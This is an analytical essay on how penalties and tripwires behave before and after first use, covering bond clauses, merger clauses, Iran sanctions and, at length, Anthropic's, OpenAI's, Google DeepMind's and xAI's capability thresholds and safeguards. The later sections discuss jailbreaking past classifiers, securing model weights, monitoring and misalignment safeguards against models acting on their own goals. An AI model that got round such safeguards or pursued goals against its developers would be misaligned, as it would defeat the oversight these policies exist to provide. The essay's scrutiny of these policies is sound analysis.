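The evidence on particles comes from satellites, which measure how much dust, soot and other particles block sunlight. *Firm Behavior under Unanticipated Change in Regulation*, a 2020 draft by Zhang, Li and Khanna, compared readings within three kilometres of each plant during the furlough with those from the preceding two months, then did the same for the five previous winters. The difference suggested that the furlough raised the readings by about 15%. Penn State's *Power plants may emit more pollution during government shutdowns* gives the published increase as 0.018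 to 0.022 on a scale where the national average is 0.1 to 0.15. Something else unusual about that winter could have affected the estimate, because there were no coal plants outside the shutdown to compare with.

State agencies carry out most air pollution inspections in the United States, and they kept working during the shutdown. A complete end to inspections might therefore have had a larger effect. A longer interruption might also have led companies to stop maintaining their equipment or put off replacing it, which they had little time to do in 30 days. The furlough is good evidence that federal inspectors were restraining some plants, but it does not provide a reliable estimate of how much they would pollute without any enforcement.

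### The equal-treatment clause in government bonds

The first use of a dormant clause may reveal a power that nobody had known about. Government bonds have long contained a *pari passu* clause (Latin for "on an equal footing"), which usually promises that the bonds will rank equally with the government's other unsecured foreign debts. For decades few people in the market clearly understood what this added, and drafters copied the clause from one contract to the next because it seemed harmless.

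Elliott Associates, an American investment fund, bought Peruvian debt at a discount in the 1990s and refused to join the other creditors in accepting less than they were owed. In September 2000 it persuaded a court in Brussels that the clause entitled it to a share of any payment Peru made to those creditors. The court blocked a payment Peru was about to send through Euroclear, a Belgian clearing house. Peru then paid Elliott more than $55 million rather than default on its new bonds.

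Lawyers made no attempt to clarify the clause in more than 90% of the contracts issued afterwards, according to Gulati and Scott's *The Three and a Half Minute Transaction* (2012). The book blames the way large law firms work, since they depend on completing many deals quickly and the lawyers who draft a bond rarely have to deal with a default years later.

The clause cost Argentina much more. Argentina defaulted in 2001, and creditors holding more than 90% of the debt eventually exchanged it for new bonds worth much less, but NML Capital, an affiliate of Elliott, held out. In December 2011 a federal court in New York ruled that Argentina had broken the clause. The court later barred Argentina from paying all the interest due on the new bonds unless it also paid NML everything due on the old ones, including the principal. Argentina defaulted on the new bonds in 2014 and settled with the holdouts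 for billions of dollars in 2016.

The court had attached importance to the words "in right of payment", which only some bonds included. Choi, Gulati and Scott (2017), in *Variation in Boilerplate*, used this difference to test whether drafters had chosen their wording deliberately. They examined 691 foreign-law bond offerings by 90 governments between June 2011 and December 2016. The table shows how the wording changed. Its second column gives the risk that holdouts could block a restructuring if courts followed the New York ruling.

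| Promise in the clause | Risk from holdouts | Share of offerings in 2011 | Share of offerings in 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rank | Low | 22.6% | 69.4% |
| Equal rank in right of payment | High | 30.2% | 8.3% |
| Equal and proportionate payment | High | 0% | 0.8% |
| Any of these, subject to the government's own laws | Lowest | 47.2% | 21.5% |

Almost all the changes to the core wording came after October 2014, when lawyers and officials met in New York and Washington to agree on a standard version. Before then, only three governments had removed the reference to payment. Others added a warning to investors or a note on how they interpreted the clause, especially if they had recently defaulted or used one of the busiest law firms. *The Black Hole Problem in Commercial Boilerplate* (2017) estimates that governments issued trillions of dollars of bonds with an uncorrected clause in the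 meantime.

Drafters told Choi and colleagues they had waited partly because a higher court might reverse the ruling. They also worried that new wording would cast doubt on a government's older bonds, and nobody wanted to depart from the standard first. The International Monetary Fund pressed governments to adopt the new version, which might explain why riskier clauses disappeared. But 12 governments also gave up the version that had protected them best against holdouts, which made the clause subject to their own laws. This suggests they cared more about having the standard wording than about the protection they already had.

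Hardly anyone thought the clause prohibited governments in default from paying some creditors and not others, and governments had done so without any apparent fear of it. The long period before the first case was therefore not evidence of deterrence. The clause's survival in later contracts also did not show that the parties approved of the courts' reading, because changing the standard clause in government bonds required many competing firms to act together. Banks, by contrast, often renegotiate loan covenants one borrower at a time.

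Even the first use of the clause left its force uncertain. In December 2016 the judge who had ruled against Argentina explained that he had relied on the country's misconduct towards creditors and the court as well as on the wording of its bonds. A government that defaulted but cooperated with the court might therefore have less to fear from the clause.

Other clauses may contain similar surprises. *Contractual Landmines* (Scott, Choi and Gulati, 2024) found 17 kinds of unusual wording in a sample of government bonds that gave one side an unexpected advantage. Some were drafting errors and others seemed deliberate. Lawyers usually discovered them only when a default approached. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, for example, lawyers found more than half a dozen in Russian bonds that investors had previously traded with little concern for the terms.

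### The clause that lets a buyer leave a merger

Merger contracts contain a much better understood clause, the *material adverse effect* or material adverse change clause. It lets the buyer withdraw if the target company suffers such an effect between signing and completion, which can be several months apart. The parties usually agree on exceptions for events that affect the whole economy, such as a recession or a war, and the buyer has to accept those.

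Until 2018, Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, had never allowed a buyer to leave a merger because of a material adverse effect on the company being bought. Fresenius, a German healthcare company, had agreed in 2017 to buy the drug maker Akorn for $34 a share. Akorn's annual earnings then fell by more than half, and Fresenius found serious problems with the data Akorn had given to drug regulators. Fresenius tried to abandon the purchase, and Delaware's Court of Chancery ruled in its favor on 1 October 2018. The state's highest court upheld the decision on 7 December (Micheletti and Atkins 2018, *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Akorn*).

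Buyers had been using the material adverse effect clause in negotiations for years, though court decisions alone would have suggested that it had no practical force. Slack and Glasser (2018) wrote that over the previous ten years many lawyers had come to believe that a court would never find a material adverse effect.

In *Material Adverse Change Clauses and Acquisition Dynamics*, Denis and Macias (2013) found that material adverse events were the underlying cause of 69% of terminations and 80% of renegotiations among acquisitions from 1998 onwards. In an earlier version, which reported somewhat lower percentages, they put the resulting change in price at 13–15%. These figures do not show that the clause caused every concession, since a buyer whose target has just lost half its earnings will ask for a lower price whatever the contract contains.

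The wording provides better evidence. Deals with fewer exceptions gave the buyer more ways out, and they tended to have higher prices, as one would expect if sellers wanted compensation for the extra risk. They also had wider *arbitrage spreads*, the gap between the agreed price and the price at which the target's shares traded before completion. If a buyer has agreed to pay $34 and the shares trade at $32, an investor can earn about 6% if the deal closes. The gap remains because the deal may not close. Investors evidently thought the exceptions affected that risk, even though no Delaware court had let a buyer withdraw.

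A seller could sensibly give in to a threat it expected to defeat in court. Suppose its shares would be worth $34 in the merger and $15 without it, and the buyer demands a 14% cut, or $4.76 a share. If a lawsuit cost nothing, the seller should accept the cut only if it saw at least a 25% chance of losing in court. If the lawsuit and delay would cost $2 a share, a chance of about 15% would be enough to justify accepting. Even a seller certain to win would do better to concede up to $2 a share than to sue.

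Quinn (2021) argues in *Mergers, MACs, and COVID-19* that scholars have overstated the clause's role in helping companies renegotiate efficiently after a shock. Many of the deals that Denis and Macias studied predate the decade in which lawyers became so sceptical, so the clause may have had less influence by 2017 than before. Still, the differences in price and trading are hard to explain if everyone regarded the clause as worthless.

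After the ruling, Slack and Glasser expected buyers to have more bargaining power. Denis predicted in Analysis Group's *Risk Allocation and Material Adverse Events in Merger Deals* that stronger rights to withdraw would bring higher initial prices but also more terminations and renegotiations. The pandemic soon gave many buyers a reason to try to withdraw. In 2020 the luxury group LVMH claimed a material adverse effect when it tried to back out of buying the jeweller Tiffany, but it settled for a price cut of only about 2.6%. LVMH had other arguments for leaving, so the cut does not measure the value of the clause.

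### The return of United Nations sanctions on Iran

Iran agreed in 2015 to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The United Nations Security Council lifted its own sanctions but kept a procedure, known as *snapback*, for restoring them. Any country in the agreement could notify the Council that Iran was seriously failing to keep its promises. The sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and the United States could each veto such a vote, so Russia and China could not use their own vetoes to protect Iran, as they could have under the usual rules. Snapback would expire on 18 October 2025.

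Iran largely kept to the limits for the first three years, but this was weak evidence that it feared snapback, because it also stood to lose increased oil sales and other benefits of the agreement. In May 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement and restored American sanctions. As Myerson's argument implies, this weakened the threat of snapback, because Iran was already suffering much of the punishment and had less to gain from complying.

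From mid-2019 Iran openly exceeded one limit after another. By April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, far above the agreed ceiling of 3.67% and close to the roughly 90% normally used in weapons. Inspectors reported the increases, so failure to detect them cannot explain why snapback remained unused. Britain, France and Germany began a formal dispute procedure in January 2020 but went no further. The United States tried to use snapback that August. Most members of the Council replied that it had lost the right to do so when it left the agreement, and they disregarded the attempt.

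The three European governments had reasons to wait. They hoped to revive the agreement, and Iran threatened to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty if the sanctions returned. They could also use the power only once, and would then have no similar threat left. In terms of the enforcement condition, they stood to lose a lot by imposing the penalty (a high k) and little by waiting another month (a low w).

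Both changed in 2025. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June, Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors, so the Europeans had less access to lose. They would also lose the power to restore sanctions if they waited past the October deadline. They offered to postpone the deadline if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. Dissatisfied with the response, they notified the Council on 28 August. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted failed on 19 September, another to delay their return failed on 26 September, and the sanctions returned that weekend. Iran, Russia and China declared the move invalid, which reduced the pressure the sanctions could exert.

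The use of snapback in 2025 does not show that Britain, France and Germany would have used it in 2021. In 2025 the mechanism was about to expire, so they had more to lose by waiting. They faced no such deadline for most of the years in which Iran was breaking the agreement.

Snapback may still have deterred something worse. European officials reportedly warned Iran in 2023 that they would trigger snapback if it enriched uranium to 90%, and Iran did not openly go that far. The effective line may have been 90%, even though the agreement set it at 3.67%. But Iran also had reason to fear an Israeli or American attack if it moved closer to a weapon, and there was no similar country that did not face snapback to compare it with.

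### Interpreting the years before first use

A successful first use proves that the penalty can be imposed at least once, but the case that produces it is seldom typical. Suppose 100 buyers go to court to leave mergers, and each has a 1% chance of winning in the 90 ordinary disputes and a 60% chance in the ten extreme ones. On average about seven would succeed, six of them in extreme cases, so the first success would most likely involve a company in as much trouble as Akorn. A buyer with an ordinary complaint would be badly mistaken to infer that its own chances had become good.

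How others react to a first use can help to show what they had believed. If similar parties suddenly start complying, they had probably underestimated the risk. If they carry on as before, they may have believed in the penalty all along, or may think the first case does not apply to them. Practical obstacles can also delay a response, as they did for three years after the New York ruling on Argentina's bonds.

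An analyst cannot tell from a penalty's first use how many parties it had deterred until then. That requires records from the earlier period, such as the prices of renegotiated mergers or a government's internal advice on whether to cross a line. Interviews are most useful if they took place before the penalty was used, because people asked afterwards may wrongly remember having expected it.

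## Anthropic's capability thresholds before and after they were reached

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, published its first frontier safety framework in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026. Outsiders can compare the nine versions and read an insider's account of why the company changed course, along with several reviews by METR.

Under early versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, when a model reached a capability threshold, the company had to move up to the next *AI Safety Level* (ASL), a set of safeguards. ASL-2 covered the models of the time. ASL-3 was mainly for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, intending to add details later. It also promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, which implied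 that it would pause if a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready.

The table lists the main changes to these tripwires, based on the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; the ability to replicate autonomously now led to more testing instead of ASL-3; full tests could be six months apart instead of three |
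| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Split the AI research threshold in two; added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Withdrew the implied pause; introduced regular risk reports |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Reworded the AI research threshold; noted that Anthropic might still choose to pause |
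| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Let the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Reworded the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Reworded the AI research threshold again |

### The ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic activated ASL-3 on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It added classifiers, separate AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers and block help with chemical and biological weapons. It also tightened security around the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy the model.

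Anthropic activated the safeguards without having established that the model had crossed the capability threshold. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, gave a personal account in February 2026. He wrote that the company activated the safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

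Karnofsky's account is also the best evidence of what Anthropic did because of the threshold as its models approached it. He believes that the models became harder to *jailbreak*, or trick into ignoring their safeguards, than they would have been without something very like the policy. Researchers gave priority to the classifiers largely because the policy called for them. Other teams then had to build the classifiers into the company's products, keep them cheap to run, handle complaints about harmless requests that they blocked, and make sure that partners selling the models ran them too. Many of these people were busy with other work, but a public goal with a senior official responsible for it, the Responsible Scaling Officer, gave them a reason to cooperate.

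The safeguards also became harder to weaken afterwards. Anthropic had published a report explaining why it thought they met the standard, and Karnofsky recalls colleagues objecting to later changes because the company would have to explain them in the next update.

Karnofsky helped design these policies, so he has an interest in showing that they work. But he doubted whether the work on jailbreaks was worth the effort, which makes him more credible than someone who reported only successes. Anthropic might have built some of the same defences anyway, to avoid a scandal or because its staff worried about biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) notes that some other companies introduced similar classifiers, though it credits its own policy with encouraging them to do so.

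The policy pushed Anthropic to limit how fast data could leave its systems, which makes it harder to steal a very large file unnoticed. Karnofsky thought this was a reasonable bet but worried that it had drawn attention away from many small, dull security improvements. Staff also disagreed about whether ASL-3 should stop even technically skilled employees with authorised access from stealing the weights. Some had a lower standard in mind, which Karnofsky thought the company could probably have met without the new limits.

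Anthropic settled much of this disagreement on 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated ASL-3. The security standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the new version extended that exclusion to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that a jailbreak was more likely than theft to give large numbers of people access to an unguarded model, and that the few employees capable of stealing one hardly changed the risk. That may be right, but a change so close to the deadline suggests that the company would have had trouble meeting the broader standard on time. An outsider who checked only whether Anthropic met its own rule in late May would have missed the change.

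The classifiers also did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic disclosed this gap in a risk report in August 2026. Its policy had allowed access controls and monitoring to replace some protections for sufficiently trusted users, so whether the gap was a breach depends partly on whether the contractors qualified. For more than a year, nothing in the public record showed that the safeguards were incomplete. Anthropic deserves credit for the disclosure, but the episode also suggests that outsiders had almost no chance of detecting such a gap without the company's help.

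### The thresholds that implied a pause

Anthropic never declared that it had reached the higher thresholds in the old policy. One covered models that could help state weapons programmes, and another covered models that could dramatically accelerate AI research. People at the company generally understood that reaching either would require it to protect its models against state-backed attackers. According to Karnofsky, its leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching these thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to build such protection in that time without pausing AI development, perhaps for years, or slowing it almost as much.

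This gave Anthropic a strong incentive not to admit that a model had crossed the threshold. Karnofsky described "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities and that the safeguards were on track. He did not think the pressure had led the company to make any unreasonable judgements, but he had felt it himself.

Karnofsky had been pressing for a less rigid policy since February 2025 and led the work on its replacement, so he had a motive to emphasise the old policy's faults. But the pressure he described reflects badly on his own employer and is what one would expect given the incentives. Outsiders cannot check whether Anthropic's judgements were reasonable without seeing the evidence behind them.

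The higher thresholds also did less than ASL-3 to make the company prepare. Karnofsky found that the urgency had gone because the goals were so distant. Staff could either attempt ambitious projects that would probably fail or improve security gradually and hope that the requirements would not apply soon. He concluded that a target motivates a company best when it is ambitious but achievable.

The policy carried no fine, so it would deter Anthropic from breaking its commitments only if the required response cost less than the loss of reputation from breaking them (C < R). As an invented example, suppose a broken promise would cost the company $1 billion in lost business and trust. It would then spend $100 million on classifiers and security, but it would not accept a $20 billion pause. Anthropic's good record on ASL-3 was therefore little guide to what it would do at the next level, where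 C was far larger.

Karnofsky did not expect such a policy to make any leading AI company pause or slow down significantly on its own. He thought competitors close behind would treat a pause as an opportunity, and outsiders would find it alarmist as long as the evidence of danger was ambiguous. He also pointed out that METR's original proposal had an escape clause for a company whose rivals kept going, and that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy. If he was right, Anthropic was already unlikely to pause while the promise was in force.

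Yet some staff evidently took the promise seriously, because otherwise there would have been little pressure to avoid triggering it. A tripwire can therefore distort a company's measurements even if the company would never carry out the response it promised.

### How version 3.0 withdrew the pause

Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. It moved the strongest safeguards to the industry list, which Anthropic could not "commit to following" unilaterally. Anthropic put its own plans in a Frontier Safety Roadmap with public but nonbinding goals, and promised to publish a risk report every three to six months. A separate compliance document covered its duties under California law.

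Anthropic gave three main reasons. First, it had expected capability thresholds to be clear, but models had entered a "zone of ambiguity" in which tests could not establish whether the risk was low or high. Second, governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Third, one company might be unable to achieve some of the protections alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that found that security against the most capable states was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

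These are serious reasons, and Anthropic could have hidden the problem by defining ASL-4 so that it was easy to meet, but it considered this and decided it would undermine the policy's purpose. Still, the risk that competitors would carry on during a pause was already obvious in 2023. A promise to stop is most useful when stopping would hurt the company, so withdrawing it because stopping would hurt too much removed most of its value.

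One of the objections Karnofsky answered was that Anthropic could have kept the promise until a model reached the threshold and then used the escape clause. Under METR's original proposal, a company using the clause would have had to tell its staff, its board and governments that it was continuing even though this was no longer safe. Karnofsky feared that the announcement would alarm nobody and would lead other companies to think they could drop their commitments as soon as these became inconvenient. He also thought that the last possible moment to use the clause might come fairly soon.

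He may have been right about the public reaction, but such an announcement would at least have given outsiders a clear trigger and a clear decision to judge. By revising the policy first, Anthropic ensured there would be neither. Less than nine months later, it announced that it had met a similar threshold for AI research, so the old promise might have been tested before the end of 2026.

Anthropic retained some commitments to delay, but they depend on its competitors. One applies if Anthropic has developed or is about to develop a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will do so soon. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and that its own are weaker.

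Both commitments require information that Anthropic admits it will often lack. If it has an independent 50% chance of getting strong evidence about each of four competitors' safety measures, it will have strong evidence about all four only about 6% of the time, even if all four have strong measures. A single careless competitor would also remove the second commitment. An outsider can therefore infer little from these commitments never being triggered.

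### The threshold for AI-accelerated research

Anthropic will consider its threshold for automated AI research met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if progress in AI accelerates dramatically, probably because AI is doing more of the research.

The test for acceleration is met only if Anthropic observes or expects improvement in its models' overall capabilities at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. The new rate must also be double the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and even faster acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues.

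Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and makes algorithms three times as efficient, so the effective scale of training grows by a factor of 9. At double the rate, it would grow by a factor of 9², or 81. Doubling researchers' productivity is different, because faster researchers still have to wait for computers to run their experiments.

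The choice of baseline can determine whether the threshold is met. If Anthropic's fastest earlier period was 20% faster than its average, a current pace of twice the average would be only about 1.7 times the fastest earlier pace, and would not meet the threshold.

Anthropic revised this definition in April and again on 8 July 2026. In July, it clarified that steady or slowing progress would not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic said it wanted to identify the point at which AI improvements become self-reinforcing, and that this had been hard to define. The July change took effect a week before the date its next risk report applied to.

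The revision's timing is suspicious by the test used for the PAYGO scorecards, but the revision probably did not decide the result, because it excluded only the case in which overall progress was not speeding up, and Anthropic's progress had accelerated. The words "or expect" also make the threshold easier to reach than a test based only on past results. This matters because a benchmark shows that progress has accelerated only after the research that caused it is over.

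### From "less than a factor of 2" to a threshold met

In its first risk report, in February 2026, Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophe from automated research to be very low. METR (2026) reviewed the report's section on that risk in May, found the evidence inadequate for the conclusion, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

The next report, published on 14 August, covered Anthropic's models as of 15 July. Anthropic said it had not met the threshold but was less confident of this than before, according to SiliconANGLE. The public version put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2" (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*).

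The private version was more ambiguous. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and more likely to be too high than too low, but that the company thought a true figure above two was plausible. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In Anthropic's example, that would mean effective growth of about 76 times in a year instead of the required 81. The difference is trivial given the uncertainty in such estimates. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

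METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also concluded that the models might plausibly have crossed the threshold by then. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not, so the August finding was defensible, but the public wording was misleading because it presented a close judgement as a clear result.

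METR also published a broader study that day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had given METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with researchers from 12 August to 29 October. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The table gives the main estimates, as Brinsa reports them.

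| Estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public report, as of July | Less than 2 times |
| METR's calculation from the private report, as of July | 1.97 times |
| METR's main benchmark analysis, since October 2025 | 1.9 times (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same analysis with other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's overall judgement, as of October | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have been surprising |

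METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation for the acceleration. METR attributed roughly 80% of it to AI, although this estimate was subjective and Anthropic's staff did not agree on the figure. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

These findings are relevant to every part of the acceleration test but do not settle it. METR used Anthropic's pace over a particular 19 months as its baseline, and an unusually slow period before late 2025 could make the later increase look larger. Ajeya Cotra nevertheless concluded from the study, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted version.

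Other outsiders could not check METR's conclusion properly either. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors move faster. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to verify. METR could still report its main conclusions freely and explain where the redactions mattered.

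METR had worse terms for a separate review in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers had only the internal report to work from. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it requested no redactions. The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe from AI systems pursuing goals of their own was probably low, but called Anthropic's report "far from adequate" for confidently ruling out such goals. Their criticism is good evidence that the veto had not silenced them, though Anthropic's decision not to use it does not prove that they felt free.

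Anthropic was meanwhile preparing to sell shares to the public, which required a filing describing its risks to investors. Zinner compared three versions of the filing. On 26 October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it admitted that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models.

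The day before, Anthropic had said in the document accompanying Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, that the model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. The two statements are compatible, since one was about a single model and the other about the company's expected pace. But Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind or how much faster it expected progress to become. METR listed forecasts for future models among the material it could not share, so outsiders can see little of the evidence for the decision.

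The decision fits Karnofsky's prediction that Anthropic would find it easier to be candid once an unwelcome finding no longer required a pause. But other things had changed. The models were more capable, METR had published its findings five days earlier, and American securities law can make a company liable for misleading investors. The August report was also still less candid in public than in private, six months after Anthropic had withdrawn the pause requirement. Withdrawing it may therefore have reduced the pressure against candor without eliminating it.

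### What had to happen once the threshold was met

Anthropic had to change very little on 10 November. Under the policy, it plans to carry out ambitious security research, keep and analyse records of all its critical AI development, and test its models systematically for dangerous goals. It also plans to become better at finding jailbreaks than the outside researchers it pays to look for them. But the policy describes this list as a summary of existing plans, most of which come from the non-binding roadmap. Meeting the threshold did not make these plans conditions for continuing to train or release models.

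Anthropic's clearest new obligation is to arrange an outside review whenever a risk report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. The reviewer must see an almost unredacted report and be free to publish criticism, and Anthropic must ask for the reviewer's comments within 30 days.

Even this duty may not have applied yet, because it depends on a particular model crossing the threshold. Anthropic declared the threshold met based on its expected pace, and had just concluded that Mythos 5.2 did not qualify. The commitments to delay also depend on a highly capable model, so an outsider should ask Anthropic which model, if any, it now considers highly capable.

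The company told investors it was still "evaluating the implications" and would publish further reports. Its next risk report is due by mid-February 2027, so the lack of a full outside review by early December was not a breach. METR reviewed two sections of the August report before the declaration, so that review cannot have been a response to it.

Declaring the threshold met thus triggered a real response, but one that put little burden on Anthropic. The company accepted some bad publicity and more scrutiny, which is evidence that it will apply the test even when the result is unwelcome. The episode provides almost no evidence that it would accept a long delay because its policy required one.

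### The delays announced on 30 November

Twenty days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced measures that looked much more like the old pause. The company had delayed the start of *pretraining* for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training. Anthropic had also stopped general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI.

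The timing and the 14-day wait both suggest a connection with the threshold, since the wait directly slows the process that the threshold is meant to detect. But the policy did not require any of these steps. Since April it had said that Anthropic might consider a pause even where its commitments to delay did not apply, which left the choice to the company.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called the measures voluntary and presented them as first steps towards his proposed law. The law would include outside testing, embedded evaluators and speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without restraint. He had called for slower development in an essay earlier that autumn, before the company declared the threshold met. The halt to releases also concerned misuse, a different danger from accelerated research.

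The same worry about accelerating AI most likely lay behind both the declaration and the delays. Assessing the threshold may have strengthened that worry, so the policy could have contributed to the delays indirectly. To show that the policy caused them, an outsider would need evidence such as a board paper that recommended the delays because Anthropic had met the threshold. It would also help to know whether the company had planned them before November.

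The delays are also consistent with Karnofsky's view that no leading company would slow down significantly by itself because of such a policy. Six weeks is much shorter than the pause he had in mind, which could have lasted years. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

January will be a better test of whether the delay works like a tripwire. It will have worked like one if Anthropic has stated what security and alignment improvements it needs and postpones training again because it has not achieved them, but not if training starts after the planned six weeks regardless of the results.

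## Capability thresholds at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI were among the developers that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Each signatory promised to define the point at which a model's risks would become intolerable and to publish a framework for staying below it by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that point. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts four later signatories and 12 companies with a published policy.

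The commitment to publish a framework required little of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, because both had published one before the Seoul summit. OpenAI (2025) reports that it published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind dates its first version to 17 May 2024, a few days before the summit. xAI had more to do. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, it published a draft in February 2025 that consisted largely of placeholders, then a fuller version in August, six months late. The article presents the findings of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that looks for broken safety promises, so it is more likely to cover disputes than uneventful compliance.

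*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists xAI among the companies that set conditions for halting a model's release, but not among the eight that set conditions for halting its development.

### The three frameworks

| Framework | Lines that models have crossed | Lines with no announced crossing | Promised response |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | High in biology and chemistry; High and Critical in cybersecurity | Critical in biology and chemistry; Critical in AI self-improvement | High: safeguards before release, and security controls during development. Critical: safeguards during development too |
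| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (April 2026) | None as of Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, although it set off an early warning in cybersecurity | All critical capability levels, as of the same assessment | Measures to reduce the risk and to protect the model from theft |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | The 50% limit on dishonest answers | – | No release |

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document for its legal duties but described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework. OpenAI had apparently not published a new version by early December.

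Google calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In April 2026 it added a lower set, called tracked capability levels, for less extreme risks. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes this change but criticises the framework's reliance on Google's own judgement. According to ConductAtlas, Google aims to inform governments if a model reaches a critical level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety. Google would decide whether both conditions had been met, so a model may have reached a critical level even if Google has not reported one.

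Some thresholds are untriggered by design, because the European Union's Code of Practice requires signatories to define at least one level of risk that their model has not reached. A company that follows the code will therefore have an untriggered threshold however capable its models become.

### OpenAI's reading of its own rule

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, and treated it as High in cybersecurity, the first model to get that label. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold and was applying the label as a precaution. Anthropic had also applied ASL-3 without being sure that it was required.

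The dispute was over which safeguards the framework then required. The framework provides for *misalignment safeguards*, which protect against a model that acts contrary to its developer's wishes. OpenAI announced in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the safeguards associated with the High level. But Gallagher found an acknowledgement on page 29 that the measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. OpenAI argued that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require misalignment safeguards only if a model also had *long-range autonomy*, the ability to work by itself for long periods. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, both concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

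OpenAI's reading has some logic, since a model that is skilled at hacking but cannot work alone for long is probably less dangerous if it disobeys. But OpenAI said it had no robust way to measure long-range autonomy, so the safeguards would depend on a finding that it could not reliably make. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a model has this ability, and OpenAI's tests would confirm it in one out of four models that do. There would then be only a 15% chance that the safeguards apply. On the critics' reading, the High rating alone would require the safeguards.

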